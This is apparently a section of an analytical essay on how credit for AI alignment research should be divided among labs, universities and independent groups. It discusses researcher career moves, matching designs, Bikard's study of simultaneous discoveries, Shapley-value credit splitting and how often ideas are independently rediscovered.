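Christiano's own page lists a doctorate in Berkeley's theory group, then OpenAI, ARC and the US AI Safety Institute, but gives no dates. Other records supply most of them. He gave Berkeley as his affiliation in June 2016 and OpenAI in 2017, and founded ARC in 2021. He was at the institute by April 2024, when its parent agency, NIST (2024), published his biography. According to MATS's *Paul Christiano*, he is now ARC's executive director and a technical adviser at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

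Jan Leike did his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. He then spent six months at FHI and had joined DeepMind by 2017. According to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, he moved to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in May 2024. He prototyped learning from human feedback at DeepMind and worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Jan Leike*.

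Shah has worked in AI safety since 2017, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His dissertation started from the observation that people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so an AI system could infer some of their preferences from that arrangement. He was already at DeepMind when CHAI announced the dissertation on 1 January 2021, in *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021). He now heads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment.

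The credit for these researchers' work depends on whether it goes to their employer at publication, the university that trained them or the place where the idea arose:

| Work and researcher | Employer at publication | Doctorate | Where the idea arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano | OpenAI | Berkeley | University groups, 2011–2012 |
| The same paper, Leike | DeepMind | Australian National University | University groups, 2011–2012 |
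| *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), Christiano | OpenAI | Berkeley | Christiano's blog, before he joined OpenAI full-time |
| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano | ARC | Berkeley | ARC |
| InstructGPT (2022), Leike | OpenAI | Australian National University | OpenAI, 2019 |
| *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah | DeepMind | Berkeley | MIRI-supported theory and an AI Safety Camp project |

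Counted by employer, five of the six entries belong to labs and one to an independent group. Counted by doctorate, all six belong to universities. Counted by where the idea originated, two came from universities, two from independent groups and one from a lab. The sixth idea came from Christiano's blog, which could count as university work because he was at Berkeley, or as independent work because a blog isn't part of a doctorate. The six entries are well-known examples, not a random sample, so these totals don't measure each setting's actual share of the progress.

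None of the three answers shows that an institution caused the progress. Crediting the employer means assuming that the researcher would have done nothing similar elsewhere. Crediting the place of training means assuming that another university couldn't have trained the same person. Crediting the place where an idea originated leaves out the work of making it succeed. In Christiano's case that work was considerable, since he led the research for the 2017 paper, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

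### Following people who move, and matching people who don't

A researcher who changes jobs takes the same talent to a new place, so a change in output may show what the place contributes. A standard model is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \psi_{s(i,t)} + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the output of researcher $i$ in year $t$, $\alpha_i$ is the researcher's usual level, $\psi_{s(i,t)}$ is the effect of the setting where the researcher works that year, $\lambda_t$ covers changes that affect everyone, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is chance. If someone's output rises from two useful papers a year to five after moving to a lab, while that of colleagues who stayed behind rises from two to four, the estimated effect of the lab is one paper, not three.

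Colleagues who did not move are an essential comparison group because language models improved quickly in these years. Leike helped train game-playing agents at DeepMind in 2017 and a commercial language model at OpenAI in 2022, but researchers everywhere had better models by 2022. Even with a comparison group, the method fails if people move just when they are about to do their best work. A researcher who sees that an idea is ready to test on a large model has a reason to join a lab that month, and the lab's estimated effect would then include the researcher's good timing.

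Moves out of labs provide a check, because if labs raise researchers' output, leaving one should lower it. Christiano left OpenAI to start a non-profit. Adam Gleave worked in all three settings: he took a doctorate at Berkeley, worked at DeepMind and then co-founded FAR AI, according to his page there, *Adam Gleave*. But founders have to raise money and hire staff, which could reduce their research output in any setting.

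An institution's estimated effect may also come largely from the people who work there. Jerry Coughter, writing for the American non-profit SSTI, describes a study in which Amitabh Chandra and Connie Xu found that star scientists accounted for about two-thirds of the institutional effect on research. If that held for AI labs, much of OpenAI's advantage would have left with the staff who founded Anthropic.

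Small numbers are a further obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the changes in their output. If $\sigma$ is two papers a year and the true effect is one, the study needs 63 movers and 63 people who stayed. The public headcount for 2022 found only 277 full-time technical researchers in the whole field, many of them too new to have a record at two institutions.

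Matching pairs each lab researcher with a similar university researcher, for example someone with the same subject and year of doctorate and similar early publications, and compares what the two did later. This doesn't require anyone to move, but many lab researchers would have no match. Matching on just six yes-or-no characteristics creates 64 types of researcher, and the 2022 count found about 55 people at the labs.

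Matching also can't allow for characteristics that nobody recorded. Two students with identical records may choose differently because one loves running large experiments. That student would probably have run larger experiments at a university too, so part of the later difference between them would come from the student's taste. The same problem applies to projects. *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions* (Bikard, Teodoridis and Vakili, 2017) points out that academics' projects with companies may differ from their other projects, so a simple comparison can't isolate the company's effect.

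### Idea twins

Identical twins help researchers study the effects of upbringing because they have essentially the same genes. Michaël Bikard, a management scholar, applies this reasoning to simultaneous discoveries. If two teams make the same discovery at about the same time, later differences in what happens to it may be due to where each team worked.

*Made in Academia* (Bikard, 2018) compares academic and industrial science using papers that scientists habitually cite side by side, which is how they tend to share credit between rival discoverers. Bikard started with the references in 42,106 articles from 15 leading journals. He kept pairs of papers that had no author in common, came out no more than a calendar year apart, and had a co-citation index above 50%. The index is the number of articles citing both papers divided by the number citing at least one, so if 60 articles cite both,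 20 cite only the first and 20 cite only the second, it is 60%. Finally, he required that articles citing both papers always cite them next to each other.

This left 720 pairs, of which 49 had one paper from academia and one from industry. Some papers belonged to more than one pair, so the 49 pairs covered 39 discoveries reported in 90 papers. One of these discoveries was a mutation that explained obesity in a strain of diabetic mice. Millennium Pharmaceuticals and Rockefeller University each published it, but a biotechnology company that later patented an obesity treatment cited only Millennium's paper.

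Bikard examined 479 patents that cited at least one paper from these sets. He compared citations only within the same patent and the same discovery, so an inventor who read little science or a discovery that few people cared about couldn't distort the result. Inventors who cited only one twin chose the company's paper about twice as often as the academic one. They cited both in 43% of the observations. Treating each set as a pair, the chances of citation are therefore about

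$$0.43 + 0.57 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.81 \quad\text{(company)}, \qquad 0.43 + 0.57 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.62 \quad\text{(academic)}$$

Bikard reports that the academic paper's chance is about 23% lower. The gap remained when he excluded inventors who had written papers with any of the scientists, and it affected prestigious universities as well as others. In interviews, inventors told him that they trusted companies' results more because academic findings often could not be reproduced.

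Bikard's study concerns how much attention a discovery gets, not whether companies or universities are better at making discoveries, but it is still relevant to the labs' lead in citations. In Strauss and colleagues' data, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had about four times as many citations per paper as universities did. A 23% penalty for academic origin would produce a ratio of only 1.3 to one between equally good papers. Drug patents are very different from AI papers, but a lab's name would have to matter far more in AI than a company's name did in Bikard's study to explain the whole gap.

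*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) provides an automatic method for finding simultaneous discoveries and a dataset anyone can use. Finding enough simultaneous discoveries in alignment would be difficult. If 2–3% of papers have a twin, the 707 alignment papers in Kirchner and colleagues' original collection would include about 14 to 21 papers with twins. Only 7% of Bikard's pairs matched an academic paper with an industry one, and at that rate alignment would have about one suitable pair. Labs do a larger share of the work in alignment than companies do in biology, so the real number is probably higher, but it is unlikely to approach 39. The best-known candidate, the two 2023 reports on sparse autoencoders, is a poor one because the teams knew each other's work and studied models of very different sizes.

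### Sudden deaths and planned departures

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measured how much eminent scientists add to their collaborators' output. It studied the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. Most collaborations end for reasons connected with the research, such as a failing project, and those reasons may themselves reduce output. After the deaths, the collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5–8% on average and stayed lower.

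This is strong evidence that researchers depend on particular colleagues, and the loss doesn't include what the stars themselves would have discovered. But an effect of 6.5% takes a large sample to detect. If changes in collaborators' output have a standard deviation of 50%, the earlier formula gives about 930 people in each group, which is more than three times the size of the whole field in 2022.

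Alignment researchers have left institutions far more often than they have died, but their reasons for resigning may be related to the research. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. If OpenAI's safety research had then declined, the loss of their help would be one explanation, but whatever made them leave might also have discouraged the people who stayed. To use departures as it would use deaths, a study would need dozens that were unrelated to the research, such as moves for a partner's job or problems with a visa.

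FHI comes closer to a natural experiment because its researchers did not choose the change. From 2020, the university faculty that housed it stopped it from hiring or raising money. A study could track whether the output of the people who left fell. But this was only one institute, and the freeze began during the pandemic, so the result would be a case study rather than a general estimate.

### Dividing credit for joint work

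Even if every counterfactual were known, the contributions of two institutions need not add up to what they achieved together. Suppose a university has an idea for a training method and a lab has a large model to use it on. The idea alone is worth 2, the model alone is worth 1, and together they are worth 10.

Without the lab, the total would fall from 10 to 2, so the lab's marginal contribution is 8. Without the university, it would fall to 1, so the university's is 9. Each institution can therefore truthfully claim most of the achievement. The contributions add up to 17 because 7 of the 10 units exist only when both take part, and these are counted twice.

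The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the total without counting anything twice. It imagines the participants joining one at a time, credits each with what it adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of joining | University adds | Lab adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, then lab | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Lab, then university | 9 | 1 | 10 |
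| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

If $u$ is the value of the university's idea alone and $l$ is the value of the lab's model alone, the university's share is $(10 + u - l)/2$. The split therefore depends heavily on guesses about these two values. If the lab's engineers would probably have found a similar method themselves, the model alone might be worth 6. The university's share would then fall from 5.5 to 3 and the lab's would rise from 4.5 to 7, although both did the same work.

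The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. If neither institution could have done anything without a particular donor, adding the donor to the calculation gives it about 3.8, the university 3.3 and the lab 2.8. Adding the academics who published the earlier work, or the company that built the chips, would shrink everyone else's share again.

Marginal contributions can also add up to less than the total. If two teams are racing towards the same result, and their work would be worth 9 with either team alone and 10 with both, each team's marginal contribution is only 1. Both teams can therefore look unimportant, even though there would be no result if neither had done the work.

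A donor deciding whether to support the university needs to know the university's marginal contribution rather than its Shapley share. In the original example, the grant adds 9 if the lab is going ahead anyway and 2 if it isn't. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit afterwards, as long as readers can see the guesses it is based on.

### Would someone else have had the idea?

People often discount a contribution by saying that someone else would soon have made it. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews the evidence. In a 1966 survey of academic scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, in which researchers work out the shapes of proteins, found that 2.9% of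 discoveries were made by more than one team.

Clancy then estimates how long an idea would wait if its discoverer had dropped it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is $q$ each year, the chance that nobody has done so after $t$ years is

$$(1-q)^t$$

If $q$, the yearly chance that someone publishes the idea, is 2–3%, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67%. If $q$ is 10%, that chance falls to 12%. A $q$ of 10% may be realistic for ideas that scientists can see are important, because those attract more competitors. In structural biology, papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only later.

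Both estimates assume that the chance stays constant, and they come mostly from fields much larger than alignment. They still suggest that some alignment work was more likely than the rest to have happened anyway. Learning from human preferences had visible practical uses, and several university groups were working on it. Deep TAMER appeared within four months of the 2017 paper. Few people outside MIRI were working on anything like logical induction, so without MIRI it might have taken decades to appear. That doesn't make it more valuable, since a long delay matters only if people have a use for the idea.

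A simple estimate of the value of discovering an idea earlier multiplies its yearly benefit by the number of years gained. An idea worth 12 units a year that arrives four months early gains 4 units, while one worth 1 unit a year that arrives 20 years early gains 20. By this estimate, the person who discovered the second idea contributed more, although nearly everyone would call the first idea more important.

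Getting an idea earlier is worth more if there is a deadline. Suppose researchers need a reliable method before very capable AI arrives in ten years. If the idea appears in year two instead of year five, they have eight years to test it instead of five. In an exchange with Riedel about robustness papers, Jacob Steinhardt agreed that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years, but thought it unreasonable to exclude work for that reason. Three years is more than a third of the period from 2016 to 2023. But getting an idea earlier can also do harm if it speeds up the development of dangerous systems, as Habryka argued about learning from human feedback.

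Better evidence about how often several people were working on the same idea before one of them published it would help more than further argument. Structural biologists usually deposit their results in a shared database before publication, so others can see when two teams were working on the same protein, even if one published first. Alignment has no such database, but funders hold dated grant applications from all three settings. With the applicants' permission, researchers could use these to check how many people had proposed an idea before anyone published it, and where they worked.
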